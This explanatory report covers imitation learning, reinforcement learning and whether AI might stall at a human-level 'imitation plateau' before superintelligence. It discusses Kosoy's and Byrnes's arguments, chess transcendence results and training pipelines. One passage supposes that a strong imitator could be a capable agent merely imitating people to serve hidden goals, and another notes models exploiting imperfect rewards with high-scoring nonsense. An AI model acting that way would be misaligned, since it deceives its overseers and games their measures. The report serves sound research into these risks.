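# Imitation Learning, Reinforcement Learning and the Time Between Human-Level AI and Superintelligence

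## Two ways of training an AI, and the question about timing

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are the two main methods of training today's most capable AI systems. In imitation learning, a system learns to produce what a demonstrator, usually a human, would produce in the same situation. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system acts, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes the high-scoring actions more likely. Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained with both. They first learn to predict enormous amounts of mostly human text, then train on tasks where good answers are rewarded.

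An imitator learns to copy its demonstrator, so a perfect imitator of people would be about as capable as people. Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't aim to match a demonstrator, and in games like Go it has produced play far above the human level. Some researchers suspect that this difference could affect the timing of AI progress. AI might reach roughly human ability by imitation and then stay near that level for a while, if the skills learned by imitation turn out to be of little help to RL.

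### Learning by imitation

The simplest and most widely used form of imitation learning is behavior cloning. Someone records what an expert did in many situations, as pairs of a situation $s$ and an action $a$. The learner is a policy $\pi_\theta$, a function with adjustable parameters $\theta$ that gives every possible action a probability in each situation. Training adjusts the parameters to make a loss small. *LM-GRASP* (2026), a paper that applies the method to ordering jobs in a schedule, uses the standard loss, which for $N$ recorded pairs comes to:

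$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the demonstrator's actual next action, averaged over all the recorded pairs. With logarithms to base 2, the loss on a pair is 1 bit if the learner gave that action a probability of one half, and about 10 bits if it gave it one in a thousand. The formula doesn't measure whether the action was good, so the loss is lowest when the learner's probabilities match the demonstrator's, including the probabilities of mistakes.

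Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual training objective for language models is behavior cloning, if the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The expert is whoever wrote the text, and each new situation is the old text with one token added. The trained model gives a probability for whole documents as well as single tokens, because the probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before.

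Researchers call a language model with only this kind of training a base model. It imitates many writers instead of a single expert, so when given a question in the style of a homework forum, it tends to continue as the forum would, including with wrong answers. It still learns a great deal of skill, because the best way to predict the last line of a worked calculation is to be able to do the calculation.

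### Learning from reward

In RL nobody supplies the right action. The model receives a prompt $x$, writes a response $y$ and gets a reward $r(x,y)$. Training pushes up the expected reward, often with a penalty for straying from the model that RL started with:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

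Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average, over responses written by the new model, of the log of the ratio between each response's probability under the new model and its probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the new model comes to favor responses the starting model would rarely have written. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty counts against the reward. Developers add the penalty because the reward only approximates what they want, and a model trained on the reward alone can learn to produce nonsense that scores highly.

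With this penalty, the best possible policy multiplies each response's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The odds of a correct answer then rise by a factor of about 22,000. If the starting model solved a problem once in a thousand tries, its success rate rises to about 96%. A rate of once in a million rises to about 2%, and a rate of zero stays at zero. Without the penalty, this formula no longer applies, but the starting model still matters because a model can only earn reward for responses it tries at some point.

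In practice, reinforcement learning raises a model's reward by trial and error, and it falls short of the maximum. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models and much of its method, uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a batch of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the batch average. Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. As in imitation learning, training adjusts the parameters to change the log-probability of particular tokens, but here the tokens come from the model's own attempts, and the reward determines the direction and size of the change. If every attempt in the batch fails, all the rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing from them.

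Where the reward comes from also matters. In RL from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as replacing that second model with an automatic verifier that checks each response against the truth. For mathematics, the verifier might compare a final answer with the known one, and for code it might run tests. A reward learned from people's preferences is limited by what people can judge. A verifier mostly avoids that limit but works only where a program can do the checking.

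### What each signal teaches about a lemma

One small lemma is that the square of any odd number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8. A textbook proof starts with the number as $2k+1$, whose square is $4k(k+1)+1$. One of $k$ and $k+1$ is even, so $4k(k+1)$ is a multiple of 8, and the lemma follows.

An imitation learner that trains on this page gets a correction at every token. When the author factors $4k^2+4k$ into $4k(k+1)$, the learner makes its own prediction, and the loss moves that prediction toward the author's choice. This factoring step is the main idea of the proof, and the learner is given it without having to find it. If the author had made a mistake there, the loss would have moved the learner toward the mistake just as strongly. The page also leaves out anything the author tried and discarded.

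An RL learner is given the statement but no proof. Suppose it writes sixteen attempts in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and two of them pass. Training then makes everything in those two attempts more likely, including pointless detours, because the reward depends on the attempt as a whole. The useful step stands out only over many attempts. But a passing proof doesn't have to resemble anything a person wrote. An attempt that skips the algebra and checks the four possible odd remainders (1, 3, 5 and 7, whose squares are 1, 9, 25 and 49) gets the same reward.

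The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares how much information a model gets per token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, identifying the next token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 provides at most about 16 bits. For most of pretraining the figure is closer to 3, because the model can already partly predict the next token. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail verdict on a whole attempt provides at most 1 bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the model gets at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token it generates. For long software tasks, which may take a million tokens, the maximum is a millionth of a bit.

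These are upper limits on the information delivered, which differs from what the model learns, as the essay acknowledges. Much of the information from pretraining is nearly worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a message board, while knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful. Partial credit could also let RL deliver more information. The comparison is therefore better evidence about how many resources RL needs than about how much a model can learn from it.

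### How developers train a frontier model in 2026

DeepSeek's open models show the sequence most clearly. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger model in that series has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. Its pretraining, the long first stage of next-token prediction, covered 33 trillion tokens.

Between pretraining and RL, developers now usually add a stage called mid-training, which is still next-token prediction but on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical size of 100 to 500 billion tokens, at most about a fiftieth of DeepSeek-V4's pretraining, weighted toward science, mathematics and code. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe from the chipmaker NVIDIA that uses whole code repositories, commit histories and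 build logs, plus a small share of recordings of AI agents at work. Mid-training is meant to prepare the model for RL, and what a model has learned by imitation can apparently determine whether RL works at all. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* cites the OctoThinker experiment, in which the same GRPO recipe produced strong gains in reasoning on Qwen, a family of models whose mid-training was rich in worked reasoning, but failed on Llama, a family without such mid-training.

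In the next stage, post-training, DeepSeek first trained a separate specialist model for each of DeepSeek-V4's domains, including mathematics, coding and work as an agent. Each specialist went through supervised fine-tuning, again a form of imitation, on a small set of high-quality examples, and then RL with GRPO. Finally, DeepSeek merged the specialists into one model by distillation, in which the single model writes its own responses and training pulls its token probabilities toward those of the specialists.

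This last step is imitation with a machine as the demonstrator, which is not unusual. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, notes that the earlier DeepSeek-R1 went through fine-tuning, RL, more fine-tuning on the best outputs of the RL stage, and then RL again. Frontier pipelines loop between imitation and RL. Some of what a model copies in the later rounds is the product of earlier RL, so training does not divide neatly into copying humans and then improving on them.

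The training algorithms have stopped changing much, at least at DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a standard recipe with no new methods, and attributes essentially all of the model's gains to synthetic tasks and practice environments that are more numerous, more varied and easier to check.

The leading American companies disclose much less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes training on public internet data, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, followed by post-training, but gives no quantities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment but doesn't specify how much each contributed.

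This makes it hard to say how much of the effort now goes into RL. The broadest statement comes from Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind, who write in *From AGI to ASI* that over the past year mid-training and post-training have begun to match and overtake general pretraining in their use of computing power. They give no figures, and they count mid-training and fine-tuning, which are forms of imitation, together with RL, so the statement does not show that RL alone has overtaken pretraining.

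The one firm public example comes from Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, which describes a coding model for which the company scaled up RL twentyfold on an unchanged base, until post-training had used more computing power than the base model's pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studies much smaller models and points to a lower share. It finds that the best share of computing power to spend on RL rises from about 20% for a model of 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. This rise fits what Genewein and colleagues report, but frontier models are thousands of times larger, so the curve is not a reliable guide to their RL budgets.

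### Human-level AI, superintelligence and the gap between them

Genewein and colleagues also define the two levels. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Since current models already outperform people at many tasks, the first such system will be far above human level at some of them.

They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. For example, it would reliably do better on a problem than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on it for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it would take perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The Go program AlphaGo does not qualify because it excels in only one domain. A system that matched human experts in all domains without exceeding them would fall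 between the two levels.

These definitions set human-level AI at the ability of an ordinary person and superintelligence at something like that of an entire research field, so part of any interval between the two dates will come simply from where the upper bar is set. The boundaries are also blurry because AI ability is so uneven. AI systems have already produced a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, a problem that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve. Yet Genewein and colleagues describe a fairly broad consensus that the present way of training is not enough for human-level AI. The missing pieces they list include continual learning, meaning lasting gains from experience after training ends, and robust decision-making in interactive environments.

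This report calls the time between the first human-level AI and the first superintelligence the human-level period, whatever its cause or length. The period could be very short if RL builds easily on what imitation taught, because a model that has absorbed most human skills is an excellent starting point, and more practice with rewards might make it superintelligent within months. If little carries over, imitation could bring AI close to the human level and leave it there until someone finds another way to improve it. The mathematician and alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy calls such a stall the imitation plateau. People would then have AI that could do much of their own work, including research on how to make more powerful AI safe, before the more powerful AI existed. If RL cannot build far on what imitation taught, would there be a delay between the two levels, and would it last long enough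 to be useful?

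## The argument for a plateau at human level

Vanessa Kosoy proposed the imitation plateau in a short forum post around the time of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. She suggested that imitation learning might produce AI close to the human level even if the learning algorithm lacked some important ingredient of general intelligence, because the AI would be copying people who have it. But the algorithm would still lack that ingredient, so extra computing power would not easily take the AI far beyond the people it copied.

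Kosoy pictured a period in which human-level AI exists and is automating work on a large scale, but AI gets little or no smarter. The period would end when researchers, perhaps with the AI's help, found the missing ingredients. Superhuman AI would follow, possibly very quickly.

She did not expect the imitators to be exactly human. A developer could run one faster than a person thinks, remove some of the noise in human behavior, or always start it in the state of a person on a good day. Each of these changes would make it superhuman in some respects, and the gains could be large. A person who gets each step of a 50-step calculation right 98% of the time would finish without an error in about 36% of attempts. Three equally careful imitators voting on every step would do so in about 94% of attempts, if their mistakes are independent. An imitator running at ten times human speed would do a year's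 thinking in about five weeks. But these changes would not give the imitator a better way of thinking than the person had.

AI could therefore keep getting cheaper during a plateau. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms would cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year, even if the most capable models stopped improving. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Falling prices for human-level AI could change the economy enormously while the quality of the AI's best work stayed about the same.

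*The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that AI progress won't pause at the human level. It cites board games and protein structure prediction, where AI spent little or no time at the level of top professionals. These examples are weaker evidence against Kosoy than they look, because Kosoy's question is about abilities that an AI gets mainly from human examples, and these systems were corrected by something other than human skill. Go programs became superhuman by learning from wins and losses, and protein models learned from structures that scientists had measured in laboratories.

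### Why a person may be easier to model than the world

Kosoy's argument depends on realizability, a concept from learning theory. A learning problem is realizable when the process that generates the data is among the hypotheses the learner can represent. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes treats realizability as part of the background to her research, which tries to prove that particular algorithms meet precisely stated safety criteria.

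The simplest case is a learner that starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each one a weight so that the weights add up to 1, and predicts with the weighted average. Let $\mu$ be the true process and $w_\mu$ its weight. The average then gives any data $x$ a probability $\xi(x)$ of at least $w_\mu\,\mu(x)$, because the other hypotheses can only add to it. Taking logarithms gives:

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \mu(x) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

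The left side is the learner's total loss in bits. The right side is the loss of a predictor that knew the true process from the start, plus a constant. If the true process starts with a weight of one in $2^{1000}$, the learner loses at most 1,000 extra bits, however much data it sees. Over a million predictions, that averages at most a thousandth of a bit each. If the true process is not on the list, this guarantee doesn't hold, and the learner can stay badly wrong forever. Neural networks don't keep a list like this, but a network of a given size can represent only some processes, so it still matters whether the true process is among them.

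Suppose a learner has to bring ships through an estuary where the sandbanks shift with every storm. Modeling the currents and the sand well enough to plan a course might take far more computation than the learner has. In that case none of its hypotheses is true, and it may steer confidently into water that is now too shallow. A harbor pilot can't model the sand either, but she watches the color of the water, slows down when a depth reading surprises her and turns back when she is unsure. If the learner can represent the process that turns what she sees into what she does, copying her is a realizable problem even though modeling the estuary is not. By copying her, the learner picks up her habits for dealing with surprises, which it could not have worked out from its own model of the estuary.

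Kosoy wrote that literally emulating a brain would take a formidable amount of computation, but suggested that a cruder imitation might be good enough in practice. She did not claim that today's learners can represent a whole human mind. She later noted that human data mixes the person with the world around them, which makes long stretches of coherent thought harder to learn.

A theorem also favors imitation, though for a different reason. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) build their hardest cases on a tree in which every step is a choice between two branches and only one final position carries a reward. With 30 choices there are about a billion final positions, and an RL learner has to try them more or less one by one. An imitation learner can learn the path to the reward by seeing an expert take it once.

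The full theorem covers learners that start with much better information. Du and colleagues give the learner features of each situation from which a simple linear rule picks the best action by a clear margin, and they tell it exactly where every action leads. Any method that reliably finds a nearly optimal policy still needs, in the worst case, a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of steps (or the number of features, if that is smaller). Behavior cloning from an expert needs a number of demonstrations that grows only polynomially. The learner can represent the best policy, so the difficulty lies entirely in finding the reward.

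This is a worst case, because the tree gives no sign that a learner is getting closer to the reward. Real tasks often do, and a little partial credit along the way would remove most of the difficulty. More importantly, the theorem compares imitation with RL that has no expert to learn from, whereas developers start RL from an imitator. Suppose an imperfect imitator takes the right branch 90% of the time at each of the 30 choices. It reaches the reward in about 4% of its attempts, or once in 24 on average, which gives RL something to reinforce. A learner that chooses at random succeeds about once in a billion attempts.

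So imitation being easier than RL is no reason to expect RL to fail after imitation. Imitation could just as well do the hard part of the learning and make RL easier. Earlier results that Du and colleagues review suggest that the outcome depends on where RL training starts. Some RL methods have good guarantees if training starts from a range of situations that covers those the best policy would visit. A model that imitates people will reach the situations that skilled people reach. If a superhuman strategy passes through situations that people never get into, the model may be little help in finding it.

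### From a plateau to a useful period

The full argument, including what others have added since Kosoy's post, has five premises:

1. Imitating people is easier than learning to act well directly.
2. Imitation can therefore reach a near-human level while some ingredients of general intelligence are still missing.
3. RL that starts from the imitator does not supply the missing ingredients.
4. Running many copies, running them faster and using them for AI research do not supply the ingredients quickly.
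5. The resulting period is long enough and safe enough to use.

Kosoy offered premises 1 and 2 as possibilities. She did not say what the missing ingredients were, but later writers have suggested some. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes suggests continual learning. People's brains change as they learn over weeks and months. Developers of language models usually freeze the weights after training, so an imitator would have to reproduce the effects of all that learning with a network that no longer changes. In the debate published as *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, the skeptical side suggests the ability to form one's own concepts. On this view, children mostly form the idea of a chair on their own and then attach the word to it, and language models don't.

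If Byrnes is right, something important is missing, which supports Kosoy's argument. But he thinks human learning lies far outside what the imitator can represent, however long its context window. In Kosoy's terms, a person at a single moment might be realizable, but not a person who keeps learning for a year. Imitation might then stall well below the level of a competent professional and never reach a human-level plateau, which would weaken the argument.

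Premise 3 is only partly Kosoy's. She said that a near-human imitator would not scale easily to superhuman ability, but she did not discuss applying RL to a language model, which has since become standard practice. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues for the premise indirectly. AI companies pay a supply chain of firms to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. If the models were close to learning on the job as people do, he says, building in these skills beforehand would be pointless. This is a reasonable inference about what the models could do in 2025, but it is weaker evidence about what RL can eventually do, because companies would also buy such environments as a stopgap, and because a system might become superintelligent without learning the way people do.

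One reply to Byrnes is that RL could teach a model to keep learning. The model could write notes about what it has worked out, and training could reward notes that turn out to be useful later. Byrnes answers that the model would read its notes with the same unchanged weights, so if a topic is too unfamiliar for it to follow in a textbook, the notes won't help. The person who made the suggestion concedes that RL would be an inefficient way to develop this ability, but not that it is impossible. Thought experiments are unlikely to settle whether RL can produce this ability.

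Premise 3 is already false if it means that no system trained with both methods can do what people have failed to do. Besides the Navier–Stokes proof, Genewein and colleagues list AI results including faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and the discovery of nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel. The premise could still be true if it means that RL adds superhuman skill in particular areas but not whatever else general superintelligence requires.

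Kosoy's plateau could occur even with unlimited human text, because the limit comes from the learning algorithm and from the people it copies. A shortage of training data is a separate concern, and it could stop imitation before it reached the human level. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies will exhaust the supply of high-quality text later this decade, but they think companies may get past the shortage fairly smoothly by training models on their own interactions with simulations and the real world. That training is largely RL, so this solution also depends on how well RL builds on imitation. Kosoy did allow that a shortage of one kind of data could make a plateau last longer. There are far fewer competent AI researchers to imitate than people in general, so the AI might be able to do many jobs long before it could do AI research.

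Kosoy was least sure about premise 4. Others in the discussion replied that fast copies, and the training data they could produce, might soon break through any plateau, and she agreed that it could be rather short. She first thought that speeding up research with imitators might still take years, but revised this because training usually takes far more computing power than running the finished model. The first human-level imitators would therefore probably already run much faster than people, and using them to accelerate progress would be relatively easy. She guessed that this would take not much longer than deploying automation widely. Genewein and colleagues consider a plateau at or near human intelligence unlikely, at least for groups of AIs, because AIs can copy themselves along with everything they have learned, share experience directly and think faster on better hardware, and all of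 these advantages grow with computing power.

Premise 5 comes from later discussion. Kosoy wrote only that the consequences for strategy would be interesting to work out. The most direct source for the claim that the period would be safe is Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, which argues that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. But its conclusion is about imitation learners, and frontier models are now also trained with a great deal of RL.

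Kosoy herself later gave a reason to doubt that a very good imitator would be safe. A description of a human brain is extremely long, so a learner that prefers simple hypotheses gives it very little weight, even when the learner is large enough to represent it. A simpler hypothesis that predicts people equally well might describe a capable agent that imitates people because doing so serves its own goals. She thought the language models of the time were probably not at that point. But the danger would grow as learners approached the ability to represent a human mind, and the plateau depends on that same ability.

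### How long the period would last

Several routes could lead from human-level AI to superintelligence, and the human-level period ends when the fastest one gets there. Let $T_{\text{human}}$ be the date of the first human-level AI. Let $T_{\text{RL}}$, $T_{\text{group}}$ and $T_{\text{new}}$ be the dates at which superintelligence would arrive through RL on the imitator, through large collectives of imitators, and through a new learning algorithm. The length of the period is:

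$$L = \min(T_{\text{RL}},\, T_{\text{group}},\, T_{\text{new}}) - T_{\text{human}}$$

The invented numbers below show how this works. All times run from the first human-level AI.

| Case | RL on the imitator | Collectives of imitators | New learning algorithm | Length of the period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor transfer, quick new algorithm | never | 12 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| Poor transfer, slow alternatives | never | 12 years | 15 years | 12 years |
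| Good transfer, slow RL | 8 years | 12 years | 15 years | 8 years |
| Good transfer, fast RL | 6 months | 12 years | 15 years | 6 months |

Poor transfer from imitation to RL doesn't guarantee a long period between human-level AI and superintelligence, because it rules out only one route. Byrnes holds a view close to the table's first case. He doubts that language models will reach superintelligence, but in *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that a different kind of AI could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with only about 0 to 30 person-years of research. He admits that this belief is unusual, and such a jump would be very different from the history of language models. If he is right, superintelligence would follow soon after researchers found the new approach, even if RL had failed to get language models there.

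The new algorithm might also arrive soon. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was some evidence that continual learning is easier than it seems, and that the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Genewein and colleagues still consider it missing. Solving continual learning would remove the obstacle that Byrnes considers most important, though it would not necessarily produce superintelligence.

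The period between human-level AI and superintelligence could also be long without poor transfer. RL might build on imitation without any hard limit and still take many years, if each new ability takes as much practice as the Oxford Martin figures for long software tasks suggest. Training a system to run a ten-year research program would be slower still if the only reward came at the end.

The dates in the formula also affect one another. Genewein and colleagues expect progress on several routes at once, with gains on one speeding up the rest. If imitators can do useful AI research, they could bring forward all three dates, including the one for RL, by finding better training methods. A long period therefore requires every route to stay slow even with millions of AI researchers working on it.

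Poor transfer could even make the period shorter, because $T_{\text{human}}$ may depend on RL too. Kosoy supposed that imitation could reach roughly human level more or less by itself. If AI needs RL to get that far, and RL builds poorly on imitation, then human-level AI will come later than she imagined. It might not come until someone finds the new learning algorithm, and AI trained with that algorithm might then pass human level within months.

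## How far imitation alone can go

Premises 1 and 2 are that copying people is easier than learning to act well, and that copying can bring an AI near the human level while it still lacks some ingredient of intelligence. But an imitator won't necessarily match the people it copies. It can surpass them at some things, and it may fall well short at anything that takes a person months or years to learn.

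### Beating the teachers at chess

Chess provides the clearest demonstration of an imitator outperforming the players it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three small language models, each with 50 million parameters, on games from the free chess site Lichess. The training data contained only the moves, written as text, and the result of each game, without the rules, the board positions or the players' ratings. The three models' training games were limited to players rated at most 1000, 1300 and 1500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different strengths, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

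The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500. A player rated 500 points higher should score about 95% against the weaker one, so the first model was far better than any player it had learned from. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players it had learned from.

The effect appeared only at a low sampling temperature. Temperature is a setting, $\tau$, that the user chooses after training. It raises each move's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose a model gives a sound move a probability of 40% and a blunder 20%. At temperature 1 it plays the sound move twice as often as the blunder, as the players it learned from did, and at temperature 0.1 it plays the sound move 1,024 times as often. The ratings near 1500 came at temperature 0.001, where the model almost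 always plays its most probable move.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator can't beat its best teacher at temperature 1. Let $f_1,\dots,f_k$ be the teachers, each supplying an equal share of the data, and let $R(f)$ be the average reward that a player $f$ earns. The imitator learns the average of the teachers' probabilities, $\bar f$, so its reward is the average of theirs:

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

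Lowering the temperature turns the average into a vote, because the model plays the move with the highest total probability across all the teachers. The best move can win this vote easily, even when the teachers are weak. Suppose a single teacher plays the best move 10% of the time and otherwise picks at random among 30 legal moves, including the best one. The best move then gets 13% of the probability and every other move gets 3%, so a low-temperature copy of this teacher plays perfectly.

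A vote can also combine what different people know. Suppose five specialists each play perfectly in a different fifth of all positions and at random in the rest. In any position, a copy trained equally on all five gives the best move about 23% of the probability and every other move under 3%. If it always picks the most likely move, it plays perfectly in every position, which none of the specialists does.

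Both examples work only if the teachers' errors are scattered. If most players make the same mistake, the majority vote will repeat it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why their third model failed to improve on its teachers. They suggest that a 1000-rated player looks like a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't look like a 2000-rated player who makes random slips. They found less variety in the moves of the stronger groups, but they could measure it only in positions that came up often, which leaves out most of the middle of the game.

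The gains came mostly from avoiding blunders. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. The model matched Stockfish's first choice on 30% of moves, up from 23%, so it still missed the best move most of the time. Lichess starts new players at 1500, so the whole effect took place among ordinary players. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model could find solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

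This moderately supports premise 2. A language model learns from millions of people who know different things and make different mistakes, so it could become better informed than any one of them and more reliable than most. Imitation alone could therefore put it above the median person on many tasks. But choosing the most common answer can't produce an idea that none of the writers had, and on a question that most writers get wrong, the model's most likely answer is wrong unless something in the prompt points it toward the experts.

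### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

The proof about temperature 1 assumes that the teachers choose their moves from the same information the model has, but writers often know things that a reader hasn't seen yet. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The writer picked the primes and multiplied them. A language model reads from left to right, so when it sees 8,633 it has to predict 89 and 97. To do that it has to factor the product, which becomes much harder than multiplying as the primes get longer.

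Scientific papers have the same structure, because the scientists ran their experiment before they wrote up the results, whereas the model has to predict the results from the description of the method. Even when the writer had no such extra information, they may have spent hours on a paragraph that the model must predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each token.

Yudkowsky also distinguishes predicting a mistake from making one. An actress who can foresee a man's errors can reproduce them in her performance without being as error-prone as he is. Likewise, a language model that writes like a careless student need not be careless itself. He concludes that such models are predictors, not imitators, and that their training task is harder than being a human.

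The training task continues to reward skill beyond the human level. A model that could perfectly predict papers' results sections from their methods sections would be a superhuman scientist, even at temperature 1, because the text it learned to match includes the results of real experiments. The performance ceiling in the chess proof does not apply when the people being imitated know more than the prompt shows.

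But not every learner keeps improving without limit at a task that has no ceiling. Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* pointed out that chess and calculating the digits of pi have no human ceiling either, and neither does being a human, since cleverer people do better at that too. What a particular model learns depends on its size, its architecture and how its training proceeds. Yudkowsky fell back on the weaker claim that being human isn't enough to solve the prediction task. One reviewer thought the question no longer mattered in practice by 2024, because developers had stopped training their models on prediction alone.

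The strength of the incentive to learn a skill also matters. A model that can't factor spreads its probability over the plausible primes and loses a few bits on a line that makes up a tiny share of its data. Learning to factor would therefore reduce its training loss much less than getting slightly better at ordinary sentences. And even if a model did learn superhuman chemistry in order to predict papers, it would still write mediocre chemistry when continuing a mediocre chemist's notes, so somebody would have to find a way to elicit the better chemistry.

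This complicates premise 1. Perfectly predicting everything people write is harder than being a person. But Kosoy's argument requires only copying people well enough to do their jobs, which is a much lower standard.

### Copying a player and copying how it learns

The main argument that imitation alone is not enough comes from Steven Byrnes, who claims that imitators can't copy continual learning, the possible missing ingredient introduced above. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that the most visible sign of this gap is that a language model usually can't remember in one conversation what it discussed in the last.

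The kind of learning Byrnes has in mind requires more than memory. His standard examples are the human brain, a program that learned to play Atari video games, and AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Each has one rule for choosing its next action and another that permanently changes its internal settings to make later actions better. This kind of learning can go from nothing to expertise, with each advance building on earlier ones, and it can produce ideas that nobody showed the learner, as when people invented mathematics and science.

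He then imagines training a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the Atari program's moves as that program learns the game Breakout, from its first random moves through a million steps of improvement. The transformer's weights are then frozen. He argues that it can probably play as the program did at any stage it was trained on.

If the Atari program and the transformer both keep playing, the Atari program goes on improving because each step of learning changes its weights. The transformer's weights no longer change, so to keep up it would have to compute what millions of further weight changes would do to a different network, using only its activations, the temporary numbers it produces as it reads.

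An ideal imitator could do this. Byrnes has in mind Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every possible program and needs unlimited computing power. One of those programs is the Atari program with its learning rule, so the ideal imitator would eventually identify it and run it. A transformer can only choose among the computations that transformers perform, and Byrnes thinks the learning program is far outside that set. He says the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will know after millions of steps is to run it for millions of steps, which is no longer imitation learning.

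Byrnes makes the same distinction for people. A language model can imitate a man, Joe, as he is today. It can also imitate Joe after a month of studying category theory, because many people who know some category theory have written about it. Byrnes thinks it can't imitate the month of learning itself, at least not in a way that would extend to someone who spends years building a field that no one has written about. He accepts that a model might reproduce what a group of geniuses could learn in a minute. He also warns readers not to conclude that language models are stupid or that they can't become superintelligent.

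In a related exchange with a researcher who hoped to build safe AI out of human imitators, Byrnes turned the claim into a test. Suppose we train AlphaZero at chess only until it reaches a rating of 2500, about grandmaster strength, and save copies of it at every level along the way. We then train a transformer on those copies in whatever way seems best, and ask it to continue the trend with its weights frozen and no games against itself. Byrnes asked whether it could reach 3500, as AlphaZero would by playing millions more games. A 2500-rated player would score about one point in 300 games against a 3500-rated one.

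Neither side doubted that a network could copy the 2500-rated player, but it was less clear that one could copy how AlphaZero improves. Before each move, AlphaZero searches ahead, running its network thousands of times. At the end of the game, the rules determine who won, and training adjusts the network based on the result. AlphaZero repeats this over tens of millions of games.

Each round adds new information, because the search and the rules of chess reveal which moves work. The transformer's records stop at a rating of 2500. They show which bad habits faded as ratings rose, and a good learner might project those trends a little further. A low temperature might also help, as it did on Lichess. But when two moves look equally good to a grandmaster, the records don't show which one loses by force twenty moves later, and the transformer would need thousands of such facts to reach 3500.

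Byrnes's opponent agreed that current imitation learners would fail the test. He expected future ones to pass if they had access to the chess simulator and could play about as many games as AlphaZero. That changes the test a good deal, because an imitation learner that plays millions of games gets the same outside information as AlphaZero. The remaining dispute is whether imitation could teach it to use that information.

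### The case that frozen weights are enough, or nearly

One reply is that a language model could carry out AlphaZero's method in writing. Another participant in the exchange sketched how this would work for Go. A Go board has 361 points, so the model can write down a position, with an estimate of how good each move is, in a few hundred tokens. It lists the 14 most promising moves, then the 14 most promising replies to each, which makes 196 positions to evaluate. It uses those evaluations to correct its estimates for the original position. Training then moves the model toward the corrected estimates, and the cycle repeats.

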